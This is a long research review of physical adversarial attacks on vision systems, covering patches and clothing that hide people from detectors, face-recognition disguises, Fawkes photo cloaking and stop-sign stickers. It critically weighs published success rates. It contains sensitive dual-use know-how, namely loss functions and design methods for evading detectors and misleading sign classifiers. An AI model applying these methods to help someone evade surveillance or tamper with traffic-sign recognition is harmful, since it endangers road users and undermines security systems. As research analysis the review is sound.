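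Three actors then wore the printed clothes and turned in a circle 3 metres from a camera. The clothes succeeded against Faster R-CNN in 85.94% of 192 frames, compared with 19.27% for clothes designed without simulated stretching and folding, and 0% for random camouflage. This is stronger evidence of hiding than the 2022 result, because a badly placed box is less likely to count as a success. However, the designers could study this detector in full. In digital transfer tests, the pattern fooled the closely related Mask R-CNN 92% of the time but YOLOv3 only 28%.

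### A transferable patch from 2026

In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to improve transfer by attacking several stages of a detector at once. Their patch, TriPatch, lowers the confidence of "person" boxes, pushes the boxes away from the person, and interferes with the step that removes overlapping boxes. Another loss term keeps the colours printable and the pattern smooth.

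In digital tests on eight detectors, mAP fell below 45% for every pairing of a training detector with a test detector. When the same detector was used for both, mAP on the pedestrian photographs that Thys and colleagues had used ranged from 0.89% for YOLOv2 to 28.40% for Faster R-CNN. YOLOv9, the newest detector tested, scored 6.95%. The transfer figures are hard to interpret in detail because the results table's labels contradict the text about which detector was used for training and which for testing.

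Like Thys and colleagues, the researchers treated each detector's output on clean images as the ground truth. They compared TriPatch with five other attacks but not with a plain or noisy patch, so the figures do not separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering the body. Readers also cannot safely compare these figures with those from other papers. For example, Yan and colleagues report an mAP of 5.66% on YOLOv2 for the method of Thys and colleagues, whereas Hu and colleagues measured 35% in 2022 with the original patch and the same set of photographs.

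The physical tests used a 24 cm patch at distances of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, with the wearer facing the camera or turned 30 degrees to either side. Yan and colleagues ran 20 trials in each position and reported high success rates, especially from the front. They call 1.5 metres far range for surveillance, but Xu and colleagues had already tested shirts at several times that distance. The sample is also small, so even if all 20 trials in a position succeeded, the true failure rate there could be as high as 14%, with 95% confidence.

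### Clothing for visible and thermal cameras

A thermal camera records heat, so a pattern that differs only in colour does not affect it. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (Zhu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes clothing designed to fool detectors that use both visible-light and thermal images. The clothing combines printed fabric with areas of metal film, which look cooler to a thermal camera.

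Each small square of the garment can be either fabric or film, so the search has to choose a material for every square and colours for the fabric ones. In each round, the program fixed the material of a random 70% of the squares and adjusted their colours. For the rest, it kept the colours and adjusted the material. Digital success rates against the five detectors averaged 99.6% with this procedure, compared with a range of 46% to 88% without it.

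The physical test was much broader than the earlier ones. Five volunteers appeared in 116 videos, indoors and outdoors, from morning to nightfall, at distances of 2 to 15 metres and from all angles. The researchers extracted 5,220 pairs of visible and thermal images from the videos.

| Detector | Ordinary clothes | Earlier visible-thermal patch | New clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merges the two images at the start | 15.2% | 33.4% | 73.5% |
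| Merges them partway through | 19.6% | 33.3% | 76.5% |
| Merges the final predictions | 15.3% | 27.6% | 79.2% |
| YOLOv11, visible image only | 9.4% | 21.0% | 61.2% |
| YOLOv11, thermal image only | 11.6% | 22.2% | 64.4% |

In the physical test, the new clothing succeeded 71% of the time on average, but the detectors also missed people in ordinary clothes 14% of the time, so the clothing added about 57 percentage points. In the digital tests, the detectors had missed people in ordinary clothes less than 0.5% of the time. The researchers also required an IoU of 0.5 for a detection, a rule that three of them had criticised in 2023, so some of the successes may be cases where the detector found the person but placed the box badly.

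The last two rows give separate results for the two cameras. If a system raised an alarm whenever either version of YOLOv11 found someone, the wearer would have to fool both at the same moment. Assuming both rates come from the same image pairs, the wearer fooled both in somewhere between 26% and 61% of them.

In digital tests, patterns designed for any one of the detectors that merge the images fooled YOLOv11 at most 1% of the time. A pattern trained on all the target detectors together fooled it 96% of the time. The same pattern also fooled four detectors not used in its training between 76% and 99% of the time. Training on several detector designs can therefore greatly improve transfer in simulation, at least to detectors similar to those used in training.

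## Repeating the patch attacks under changed light, distance, camera and detector

Adversarial patches can still hide people from detectors when the test conditions change, but a patch usually works only near the conditions its designers allowed for. A patch that works in a photograph may fail when the light gets brighter, the person steps back or someone films the scene with another phone. Some newer patches, designed with these failures in mind, work under a much wider range of conditions.

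### One scene, with printed and pasted patches

In *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024) filmed a patch in one indoor scene under controlled light and tried to reproduce each change on a computer, to find out what printing changes. The scene contained a few objects, including a bottle, a tennis racket and a picture of a person. Their main patch attacks YOLOv3 and can suppress detection of an object without touching it. They measured the detector's mAP on the scene, so a higher mAP means a weaker patch.

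Changes in geometry affected the printed and pasted patches similarly, although the pasted one was stronger. Both still worked when tilted up to about 40 degrees away from the camera, but failed when turned more than 20 degrees like a steering wheel. A patch 30% as wide as the image suppressed many more detections than one 12% as wide.

The researchers fixed the camera's exposure time and turned up the lamp until parts of the image became pure white. At that point the printed patch stopped working and mAP rose to its level without a patch, while the pasted patch worked about equally well at every brightness. Dimming the light made little difference to the printed patch. A camera with automatic exposure would correct for some of the extra light, so this failure mainly applies to scenes too bright for the camera's settings.

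The largest reported gap between real and digitally simulated conditions came from coloured light. Schack and colleagues lit the scene with a coloured lamp, then trained a small neural network to find the digital changes in hue, brightness, contrast and saturation that best imitated it. In one matched pair of images, mAP was 0.40 under the real lamp and 0.14 in the imitation, so the patch did much less damage under the real lamp. The network was trained on only 23 images and imitated the lamp imperfectly, which may explain some of the gap. A test across the whole colour wheel is better evidence. The printed patch failed under light from roughly blue to magenta, while shifting the hue digitally caused only slight disturbances, and at different hues.

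The researchers also tested small patches that overlap a single object, this time against YOLOv5. One patch cut the detector's confidence in the tennis racket from 0.92 to 0.13, but tilting the patch 30 degrees up or down raised it to between 0.60 and 0.77. With the cup, the same tilt made no difference in one direction and partly undid the attack in the other.

### A failure from the air

Distance caused a more complete failure in a RAND Corporation test. Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, filmed a Jeep in the California desert from a drone, mostly from about 120 metres up. They fixed a patch 1.2 metres square to its roof and laid others along its route. The patches were decoys, meant to make the detector report false objects on the patch and overlook real vehicles nearby. They tested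 the patches against four versions of Faster R-CNN, three of which had extra training on overhead images.

The pasted patches worked well. On images from a low-flying drone, the larger patch cut mean average precision (mAP) from 0.71 to 0.02, while a patch of random pixels left it at 0.71. In the desert footage, however, the researchers found no frame in which a printed patch worked as intended.

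They then looked for the cause of the failure. The printed patches did produce false detections in close-up phone photographs, and a patch pasted digitally into a desert image also worked, so neither the printing nor the desert was enough to explain it. Scale was a better explanation, because shrinking either the patch or the background to 89.5% of its size in a digital test removed the effect completely.

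The researchers trained one patch with random resizing between half and double its original size, but the real mismatch was far larger. In satellite images where each pixel covers 30 cm, a patch 160 pixels wide represents a square 48 metres across, about 40 times the width of the printed patch.

Hartnett and colleagues concluded that patches do not seriously threaten overhead detectors, at least with current methods. Their evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that a patch trained at the wrong scale fails. An attacker who knew the camera's height could train for the right scale, but that might not help much against a satellite, because a 1.2-metre patch would be only four pixels wide at that resolution, leaving almost no room for a pattern.

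### Designing patches for distance

When an image shrinks, neighbouring pixels blend together and fine detail disappears. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (Bagley, Meakin and colleagues, 2025) describes patches built from small areas of uniform colour, which survive this blending better. The program adjusted their boundaries and colours as it trained the patch against YOLOv2.

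The researchers displayed the patches on a screen in front of life-size cardboard cut-outs of celebrities, in a laboratory with controlled lighting. This let them change the patch while keeping the pose, position and light the same. They filmed from distances of 2 to 9 metres and used a blank screen and random noise as controls.

The new patches lowered the detector's score more than the patch by Thys and colleagues at most distances tested, so designing for scale improved the attack. All the trained patches tended to weaken with distance, but unevenly, with large jumps that the researchers could not fully explain. In a less controlled test with real people, both kinds of patch failed in most positions tried.

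*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend in a broader physical test. It used 30 printed patches and 540 frames captured with an iPhone at 3, 6 and 9 metres, under five levels of light and from many angles. The AP for detecting people rose from about 60% at the shortest distance to 85% at the longest. People are normally harder to detect from farther away, so the patches must have weakened quickly with distance. They also worked better in dim light, which fits the result from the indoor scene. The test averaged only 18 frames per patch, so it is better evidence for the general trend than for how any one patch behaves.

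### Changing the viewpoint and the scene

Most digital tests paste a flat patch into a photograph and stretch it to imitate a new viewpoint. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) compared this method with a program that builds a three-dimensional model of a real scene from photographs, attaches the patch to an object's surface and produces images from any camera position. They checked both methods against real photographs of seven objects, including road signs, a laptop and a book, with printed patches attached. An attack succeeded if it made an image classifier give the wrong label the attacker had chosen.

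| Distance and viewing angle | Success in real photographs | Predicted by pasting | Predicted by reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m, under 15° | 62.57% | 50.02% | 58.55% |
| Under 1 m, 45° or more | 0.19% | 59.85% | 0.00% |
| 1 to 3 m, 45° or more | 66.89% | 55.60% | 61.63% |
| 3 m or more, under 15° | 24.70% | 13.89% | 42.17% |
| All photographs | 45.26% | 51.72% | 45.96% |

Pasting looks fairly accurate overall because its errors partly cancel out. Close up and at a steep angle, it predicted that the patch would work 60% of the time, but the patch almost never worked. Between 1 and 3 metres, however, steep angles had the highest real success rate of any group. The reconstruction was much more accurate at short range but overestimated success beyond 3 metres, so Yuan and Zhang drew their main conclusions from shorter distances.

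They then reconstructed 87 other scenes and produced 2,457 views of each. Some of the attacks tested were meant to make detectors miss an object. The program had designed each patch from a single view, and success was generally highest near that view and fell as the camera moved away. In the driving scenes, the patches worked over a lopsided range of views, because a car passes a roadside sign from one side. Rolling the camera made little difference in this study, although a similar rotation had disabled the patch in the indoor scene of another.

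Training a patch on random changes of viewpoint widened the range of views in which it worked. Penalties for unprintable colours and speckled patterns, which Thys and colleagues had also used, did little to widen that range.

### The camera's own processing

Before a detector receives an image, the camera removes noise, corrects the colours and adjusts the brightness. Cameras do this differently, and an attack can depend on the details. *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021) describes attacks that fool a classifier more than 90% of the time through one camera's processing or lens, but do not affect the same classifier when it is used with other cameras.

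Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection*, measured how much the camera affects patch attacks on person detection. They used six cameras, four of them in phones, to photograph a person holding printed patches, and ran YOLOv5 on the images. The table gives the attack success rates, each based on 20 images.

| Patch | Sony | Canon | iPhone | Redmi | Huawei | Samsung |
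|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Method of Thys and colleagues | 20% | 35% | 0% | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| New method without camera simulation | 55% | 70% | 60% | 75% | 85% | 75% |
| Full new method | 95% | 95% | 100% | 90% | 100% | 95% |

The older method worked in seven of the Canon images and none of the iPhone images, which shows that footage from one camera is weak evidence about another. This test was not a direct repeat of the original demonstration, which used YOLOv2.

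The new method adds a simulated camera to the training. The program improves the patch for 20 steps, then spends 20 steps adjusting six of the camera's settings to weaken the patch, and repeats the cycle. The patch therefore has to work even under the settings that are worst for it. The average success rate was 70% with no simulated camera, 68% with camera settings chosen at random, and 96% with settings chosen to weaken the patch.

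The result is strong evidence that designers can overcome differences between cameras, at least for one person in nearly the same position in every photograph. The experiment did not test whether the patch also works under large changes in distance or angle.

### Newer detectors

A patch may also fail because the camera uses a different detector from the one the patch was trained on. Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2024), in *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection*, trained 280 patches on 28 detectors and tested them against all 28. The detectors included YOLOv7 to YOLOv10 and RT-DETR, which has a different design. The large YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 models were the most resistant to patches trained on other kinds of detector, and patches trained on these two families transferred best. An attacker who does not know which detector is in use should do better with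 a patch trained on a large recent model than on an old or small one.

These tests used only pasted patches. A plain mid-grey square also lowered the score of every detector. Bayer and colleagues suspect this is because training software uses the same grey to fill gaps between images.

Bagley and colleagues found that transfer varied widely within one family of detectors. In digital tests, their patches trained on YOLOv2 reduced AP to 27–34% on the smallest version of YOLOv5, while random noise left it at 92%. On the largest version, AP was about 78% with the patches and 88% with noise. They also tried transfer with physical patches, but wrote that the results "were not good enough to be reported". If other researchers leave out similar failures, published success rates will make transfer look easier than it is.

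Newer attacks have nevertheless improved. *UV-Attack* (2025) describes clothing patterns trained on a model of the moving human body. They succeeded 92.7% of the time against Faster R-CNN across varied poses in video, compared with 28.5% for AdvCamou, an earlier attack. Against YOLOv8, which the attackers treated as a black box, the rate was 49.5%. *DAP* (Guesmi et al., 2024) reports 65% physical success against a small version of YOLOv3 running in smart cameras, based on 100 test samples with varied distances, angles and lighting. Its digital success rate of 82.28% was against YOLOv7, so the difference between the two rates does not measure the effect of printing.

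### Detectors with added defences

Many defences look for a patch in the image and remove it before the detector runs. In digital tests by Zheng and colleagues, patches designed to hide people reduced AP to an average of 31% across 11 detectors, and the three best defences raised it to about 76%. Defences that did well in digital tests generally also worked on printed patches. One exception was PAD, which sometimes mistook people for patches and removed them. Adaptive attacks got past several of the defences, as they had with defences for image classifiers.

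Larger patterns are harder to remove. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods in the Physical World*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) first tested a defence that limits unusually strong signals inside the detector. It helped against patches of the usual size, but stopped helping when they made the patches one and a half times as wide and adapted them to the defence. They then designed a shirt and trousers to fool three detectors at once: an undefended Faster R-CNN, one with this defence, and one with adversarial training against small pixel changes.

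Two people wore the outfit and turned in a circle 4 metres from the camera. It succeeded in about 96% of frames against the undefended detector and in 65% to 98% against nine defended versions. The outfit had been adapted to only two of the nine defences. For every outfit tested, two of the other defences, which try to find and remove patches, gave exactly the same success rates as no defence, so they probably did not detect the clothing as a patch.

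Adapting the outfit mattered most against the adversarially trained detector. The outfit designed for all three detectors fooled this one in 65% of frames, while clothes designed for the undefended detector did so in only 5%. The 5% rate also means that the adversarially trained detector rarely missed people for other reasons. But as in several earlier clothing studies, a detection counted only if its IoU was above 0.5, which may inflate the success rates.

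The outfit also became less effective with distance against most of the nine defences, but its success rate stayed above 20% at every distance tested. From directly in front at 4 metres, the rate was above 80% against all nine.

Wei and colleagues had more success with a different defence, retraining their detector on images containing their own patches. This cut the patches' physical success rate from 96% to zero and reduced accuracy on ordinary images by less than one percentage point. That shows the defence works against the kind of patch used in the retraining. Neither study tried the harder test of retraining a detector on adversarial clothing and then redesigning the clothing to fool it.

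### From a missed box to a lost person

Surveillance systems usually include a tracker, which links detections of the same person across frames, typically by predicting where the person will appear next and matching new boxes to that prediction. If the detector misses the person for a frame or two, the tracker can keep the track open until the next detection. After a longer gap, re-identification software may recognise the person by appearance and join the two tracks. Some cars similarly keep a record of road signs they have detected.

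Suppose a detector checks 50 frames as someone walks past wearing a patch that hides them in 90% of frames on average. If the frames were independent, the chance of escaping detection in all 50 would be 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. But misses tend to come in runs, because the person's angle and distance change little from one frame to the next, so the true chance could be much higher. A tracker may also need several detections in a row before it opens a track, which would make the wearer harder to track. The average success rate per frame is therefore weak evidence of whether the system loses the person. Testers would also need to report how long the gaps last and whether the system restores the right identity afterwards.

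In their review of the field, *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026) argue that hiding someone in one frame may have little practical effect if the system recovers the person's identity later. They also note that many systems add infrared cameras at night, so a test with visible light alone may not predict how such a system will behave. The review gives good reasons to test whole systems, but it contains no new experiments and so does not measure how often tracking defeats a patch.

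Tracking also gives attackers new targets. Dela Cruz and colleagues describe Tracklet-Switch and the F&F Attack, which can corrupt the identities that a tracker assigns to people. The system may still detect everyone but attach one person's history to another. PapMOT, from 2024, carried out such attacks physically with printable patches. An attack like this could do lasting damage even if the detector misses few boxes and recall barely drops.

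Infrared cameras do not fully prevent these attacks either, as the fabric-and-metal clothing by Zhu and colleagues showed. Dela Cruz and colleagues describe clothing from 2026 that the wearer can heat to start an attack on both visible-light and infrared cameras, so the system might work normally until the wearer chose to evade detection.

### Which claims survive

The basic claim that a printed pattern can hide a person from a detector still holds. The tests with six cameras and nine defences are better evidence than the original footage from 2019, because the researchers counted successes and varied the conditions.

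Tests have not supported the idea that one pattern will work on most cameras and detectors. Success rates for digitally pasted patches are also poor predictors of success rates for printed ones, with errors of up to 60 percentage points for particular viewpoints. Patches can be made much more robust, but mainly to the kinds of change their designers include in training.

The claim in Thys and colleagues' title to have fooled "surveillance cameras" remains largely unproven if it means a complete surveillance system. The experiments with patches and clothing mostly scored detectors frame by frame, but a complete system may still be able to track a person whom the detector misses in most frames.

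## Disguises against face recognition, tested on later systems

Disguises have kept computers from finding a face and from identifying whose it is, but several of the best-known designs failed against later software. Photographs that people alter before posting online are the most vulnerable to newer systems, because people can't alter the copies that others already have.

### Finding a face and identifying it

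Wenger, Shan and colleagues (2021), in *SoK*, a survey of tools against face recognition, describe the usual steps. A detector finds each face in a picture and crops it out. A neural network called a feature extractor then turns the face into a list of numbers, its feature vector. Training teaches the network to give similar vectors for two photos of the same person and dissimilar ones for photos of different people. Finally, the system searches a database of named faces for the photo x′ that is closest to the new photo x, which means the one with the smallest

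‖g(x) − g(x′)‖

where g is the feature extractor. If that distance is small enough, the system returns the name stored with x′.

A face that the detector misses never reaches the later steps. If a disguise only shifts the feature vector, the system still detects the face but may return the wrong name or none.

### Make-up designed for one detector

CV Dazzle is a style of bold make-up and asymmetrical hair that Adam Harvey created in 2010 as a master's thesis at New York University. On the original thesis page, Harvey presented it as a way to prevent "face detection, tracking and recognition" by ordinary cameras. But in *CV Dazzle*, a later account of the project, he writes that the early looks attacked only detection, and only the Viola-Jones detector, which was then in wide use.

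The Viola-Jones face detector scores patterns of light and dark in 20 to 25 stages. It relies heavily on symmetry, a clear nose bridge, and dark areas around the eyes and under the nose. Harvey used an evolutionary search to find the pattern the detector scored as most face-like, then reversed its light and dark areas with make-up and hair.

Harvey tested five make-up looks against four versions of the Viola-Jones detector, three for faces seen from the front and one for profiles. The looks blocked detection in 19 of the 20 combinations. These results come from posed photographs with passport-style lighting, and Harvey warns that other lighting would change them. The test shows that make-up can defeat the detector, but it doesn't measure how often make-up would do so on a street.

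Harvey says security systems dropped Viola-Jones between about 2013 and 2016, and the project's website has advised against the five looks since 2016. Neural detectors need different designs, and Harvey produced two in 2020 but gives no success rates for them. When people report that CV Dazzle doesn't work, Harvey replies that they probably tried an old pattern on a newer algorithm. That is a fair defence of the original experiment, but people rarely know which algorithm a camera runs.

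A journalist who wore Dazzle make-up for Vice (2020) found that an iPhone would not unlock. This is weak evidence that the make-up prevented detection, because the phone may have detected a face that did not match its owner's closely enough.

### Cheek patches against unfamiliar devices

In *Got My “Invisibility” Patch*, Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2025) attacked neural face detectors whose workings they did not know. Their disguise was a pair of printed black-and-white patches, each 5 by 6 cm, worn on the cheeks.

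To design the patches, they took eight photographs of the wearer at different distances and angles and in different light. A program then computed an attention map for each photograph, which shows how much each region contributes to a detector's "face" score. It combined the maps from three public detectors and adjusted the patches to reduce

L = (1/N) Σ ‖Mᵢ − mean(Mᵢ)‖ + γ × L_tv

Here Mᵢ is the combined map for photograph i, N is the number of photographs, L_tv is the same kind of smoothness penalty that Thys and colleagues used for body patches, and γ is its weight. The first term is smallest when the map is flat and the face no longer stands out from the background. The program repeated this at least 2,000 times, which took about 15 minutes. Adding a second detector to the design process improved the patches much more than adding a third.

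Seventeen volunteers took part in the tests. The targets included the camera apps of four phones and a laptop, the payment app Alipay, and a surveillance camera that also took people's temperatures. In the examples shown, the patches hid faces from all of these systems, while patches with random patterns did not. When the surveillance camera found no face, its thermometer also stopped working.

Ma and colleagues give no success rates for these commercial products. They do give them for research detectors, with a best result of 97.5% at a distance of 60 cm. They also counted the frames in which one detector found the face on video:

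| Distance | Patches | Frames with a detected face | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cm | Yes | 3 of 575 | 0.5% |
| 60 cm | Yes | 11 of 645 | 1.7% |
| 90 cm | Yes | 19 of 352 | 5.4% |
| 30 to 90 cm | No | 647 of 647 | 100% |

The patches worked very well at these distances, but the detection rate rose tenfold between 30 and 90 cm, and many surveillance cameras are several metres away. In tests on six newer detectors, the patches lowered detection confidence in most conditions, although two detectors partly resisted them in good light. Patches 3 or 4 cm wide were much less effective.

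The patches hid faces from the iPhone's camera app but did not disrupt its face unlocking, which projects infrared dots to measure the shape of the face. They did disrupt unlocking on the other three phones, which rely on an ordinary camera. All four phones were 2018 or 2019 models, so the study is better evidence about unfamiliar devices than about the newest ones.

### Printed glasses

In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) attacked identification instead of detection. They printed colourful patterns on eyeglass frames that made a recogniser misidentify the wearer. According to the survey by Wenger and colleagues, the attack could aim for any misidentification or for a match with a particular person. The survey also lists a test on Face++, a commercial recognition service.

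Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020) objected in *Fawkes* that such accessories are conspicuous, and that designing them requires full access to the recogniser, so any update to it can break them. The glasses don't always require full access, since the later survey, which has several of the same authors, lists both white-box and black-box versions of the attack. But an attack that works without access to one recogniser may still fail on the next. The wearer also has to keep the glasses on wherever there might be a camera.

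*Novel AI Camera Camouflage*, a 2024 study, reports that in every case examined, facial tattoos failed to prevent identification unless angular lines covered nearly the whole face.

### How Fawkes cloaks a photograph

Shan and colleagues wanted to protect people who wear no disguise at all. They were responding to companies such as Clearview AI, which had collected more than 3 billion photos from the internet to build a recognition system. Their program, Fawkes, makes small changes, called a cloak, to a user's photos before the user posts them. For a user called Alice, it works as follows:

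1. Fawkes searches a public collection for a person whose feature vectors are very different from Alice's.
2. It pairs each of Alice's photos, x, with a photo of that person, x_T.
3. It looks for a change δ that minimises ‖g(x_T) − g(x + δ)‖ while keeping the visible distortion below a set limit.
4. Alice posts only the cloaked photos.

The cloaked photos still look like Alice to people, but a company that copies them stores her name with feature vectors that resemble the other person's. When a street camera later photographs Alice, the new vector is far from the stored ones and probably closer to those of someone else in the database, so the system returns the wrong name. This works better when the database contains more people. In one test, the protection rate (the share of ordinary photos of the user that the system fails to identify correctly) was 68% with two people in the database and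 over 99% with more than six.

Shan and colleagues claimed at least 95% protection no matter how the recogniser was trained, and 100% against three leading commercial services. For the commercial test, they enrolled 50 photos of one co-author with each service and submitted 32 ordinary photos of the same person.

| Service | No cloak | Normal cloak | Robust cloak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | 0% | 100% | 100% |
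| Amazon Rekognition | 0% | 34% | 100% |
| Face++ | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The researchers made the robust cloaks with an adversarially trained feature extractor, because changes that fool such a network tend to transfer better to other models. The results in the last column are impressive, but they cover only one person's photos and the services as they were in 2020.

The same paper reports that protection fell below 39% when more than 15% of the user's photos in the database were uncloaked. Protection was 64% against a recogniser much more robust than the network used to make the cloaks, although more visible changes restored it to 100%. *Oriole* (2021) used 54 high-resolution photos to test the claim that cloaks are imperceptible, and found the changes plainly visible.

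### Testing cloaks on retrained and newer recognisers

*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) tested two versions of Fawkes and a similar tool called LowKey. LowKey computes its changes against several recognisers at once and allows for blurring, which makes its cloaks more robust (*Ulixes*, 2020).

The test used more than 50,000 photos of 530 celebrities. For each of 20 celebrities in turn, the researchers cloaked every photo of that person that the recogniser would learn from, then tested it on the person's unaltered photos. Against WebFace, a standard feature extractor, the cloaks raised the error rate from 8% to between 55% and 77%.

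Radiya-Dixit and colleagues then retrained WebFace to resist the cloaks. Because the tools are public, a company can run them on photos it already has and train its network to give similar vectors for the cloaked and uncloaked versions. After this training, the recogniser made no more mistakes on people who used cloaks than on anyone else, including people whose cloaked photos were not used in the retraining. This is easier than ordinary adversarial training because the cloak on a posted photo stays the same when the network changes.

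The researchers also trained a separate program to spot cloaked photos. It had 99.8% precision and recall on people who were not in its training data. A company could use such a program to discard cloaked photos and keep any ordinary ones.

A company could also simply wait for better recognisers. The table shows which cloaks still gave substantial protection against different feature extractors.

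| Feature extractor | Fawkes 0.3 (July 2020) | LowKey (January 2021) | Fawkes 1.0 (April 2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebFace | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| FaceNet, VGG-Face, ArcFace, Celeb1M | No | Yes | Yes |
| MagFace (March 2021) | No | Yes | No |
| CLIP (January 2021), adapted to faces | No | No | No |
| WebFace, retrained on cloaked photos | No | No | No |

The table supports the claim that cloaks often fail on other recognisers, but it is weaker evidence that they fail because time has passed. Fawkes 1.0 failed to transfer to MagFace, which had already been out for a month when Fawkes 1.0 was released. LowKey still worked against MagFace, which came out two months after LowKey did.

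Ordinary training on faces made CLIP, a general image model from OpenAI, accurate at recognising them but removed most of its resistance to cloaks. The researchers recovered much of that resistance by averaging the face-trained model's weights with those of the original. The resulting recogniser had an error rate of 16% on photos cloaked with LowKey, compared with about 8% on unprotected photos.

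An experiment with ordinary photographs provides better evidence of how attacks hold up over time. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues altered images to fool four classifiers available in 2015, then tested the same images on later ones. A model from December 2015 had the right label among its top five guesses for 36% of the altered images, while one from October 2020 did so for 86%. The improvement was uneven from model to model, but the old attack had clearly become much less effective.

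### Why a posted photo cannot be protected again

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues' main argument is that the company running face recognition has the advantage of acting last. A user has to choose a cloak before posting a photo, but a company can copy the photo, keep it for years and try each new recogniser on it. If one of them resists the cloak while the user's face is still recognisable, the protection is gone. Faces change slowly enough to give the company plenty of time, since a recogniser trained on photos of someone at 20 can still identify that person reliably at 30.

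A better cloak protects only the photos that Alice has not yet posted. When the researchers cloaked all of each user's photos with the second version of Fawkes, Celeb1M got every test photo wrong. When they cloaked half with the first version instead, its error rate was only 6%, because it could still recognise people from the photos with the older cloak. For the same reason, one uncloaked photo can be enough to defeat the protection. Many people posted ordinary photos before Fawkes existed, and a company could use those alone.

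The argument assumes that the company keeps the old photos and knows whose they are. It also assumes that some future recogniser will resist the cloak, which is likely but not certain. Adding secret randomness to each user's cloak might stop a company from using the public tool to retrain its recogniser against cloaks, but nobody had shown how to do this, and the company could still wait for a better recogniser. The experiments used neatly cropped celebrity photos, with only one person using cloaks at a time, so the exact error rates may not apply to a real database.

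A cloaked photo may still mislead a stalker on the day Alice posts it, if the stalker uses an older recogniser and has no ordinary photos of her. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues worry more about people who expect the protection to last and so post photos they would otherwise have kept private.

Someone who wears printed glasses as a disguise can print a new pair if the recogniser changes, and the glasses may work even if the database already contains ordinary photos of the wearer. But the wearer first has to learn that the old pair has failed, and a surveillance system will not usually reveal this.

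### The Fawkes designers' response

Shan and colleagues acknowledged from the start that Fawkes was not future-proof, though they expected cloaks to improve along with recognisers. Ben Zhao, one of the designers, told the University of Chicago's computer science department that there might be short-term countermeasures but such tools would keep "a significant role" in the long run. In 2021 the university reported on a "cat-and-mouse arms race" between the Fawkes team and Microsoft's recognition service. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues reject the arms-race comparison because users cannot update photos that a company has already copied.

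Four of the Fawkes designers, including Wenger and Zhao, moved closer to that view in the survey they published six months after the critique. They wrote that no existing tool gave strong protection against recognisers that keep changing, and accepted that a company that keeps adapting may eventually defeat any method that corrupts its database.

They still suggested pursuing technical protections: looking for cloaks with mathematical guarantees, making photos harder to collect, and having social media platforms cloak everyone's pictures. A platform could protect photos of a user that friends post, which the user cannot do alone. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues concluded instead that people need laws restricting face recognition.

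*PuFace* (2024) describes another defence for recognisers trained on cloaked photos, and *DivTrackee versus DynTracker* (2025) addresses protection against recognisers that change over time. Even a cloak that kept working after every future update would not protect the uncloaked photos that companies already have.

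## Road-sign attacks tested on commercial cars

Attacks that fool sign-recognition models in experiments have mostly failed on production cars. Most successful demonstrations made a car misread a speed limit or report a sign that wasn't there. Hiding a real sign is harder, because many cars keep a sign in memory once they have recognised it.

### The stop-sign dispute

In 2017 two groups of researchers disagreed about whether altering a stop sign could make a self-driving car misread it. Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues had put printed stickers on a real stop sign and fooled an image classifier. Fortune (2020) later summarised the result, saying that four black-and-white stickers could make a computer vision system classify a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign.

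Their method, RP2, looks for a change δ to the sign that minimises

λ‖M·δ‖ + L_nps + E [ J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y*) ]

M is a mask that confines the change to chosen parts of the sign, such as two horizontal bars, and λ sets how heavily the search penalises large changes. L_nps penalises unprintable colours, and Thys and colleagues later used a similar penalty for body patches. The last term is the classifier's loss for the wrong label y*, averaged over photographs xᵢ of the sign from different distances and angles and in different light. Tᵢ shifts and tilts the stickers to match each photograph.

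Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) had argued shortly before, in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, that changes in distance and angle would undo such attacks. They photographed stop signs from a car, altered 100 of the pictures with three standard digital attacks, printed the results on A4 paper and photographed the prints. The table shows how often the YOLO detector found the sign.

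| Printed sign | Found at 0.5 m | Found at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 57% | 29% |
| The same method in many small steps | 29% | 27% |
| Search for a small change (L-BFGS) | 34% | 33% |

Two of the attacks roughly halved the detection rate at the shorter distance. None lowered it noticeably at the longer distance, 1.5 m, but YOLO missed most of the unaltered signs there, so the rate had little room to fall. When the researchers altered 30 other pictures to fool a sign classifier, however, the fast gradient sign method lowered the detection rate more at the longer distance. At 1.5 m, the rate was 7% for these signs and 30% for the unaltered ones.

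Lu and colleagues also fixed printed posters to a real stop sign and drove towards it several times with a webcam on the windscreen. The detector labelled one altered sign a sports ball in two frames and recognised it in all the others. Lu and colleagues argued that a car could rely on the majority result from recent frames.

The title claimed far more than this evidence supported. Unlike RP2, none of the three attacks allowed for changes in distance or angle when computing the pattern. Lu and colleagues acknowledged that their attack on the detector was "not an ideal method", because much of its computation went into outputs unrelated to stop signs. They also acknowledged that they had barely tested the effect of angle.

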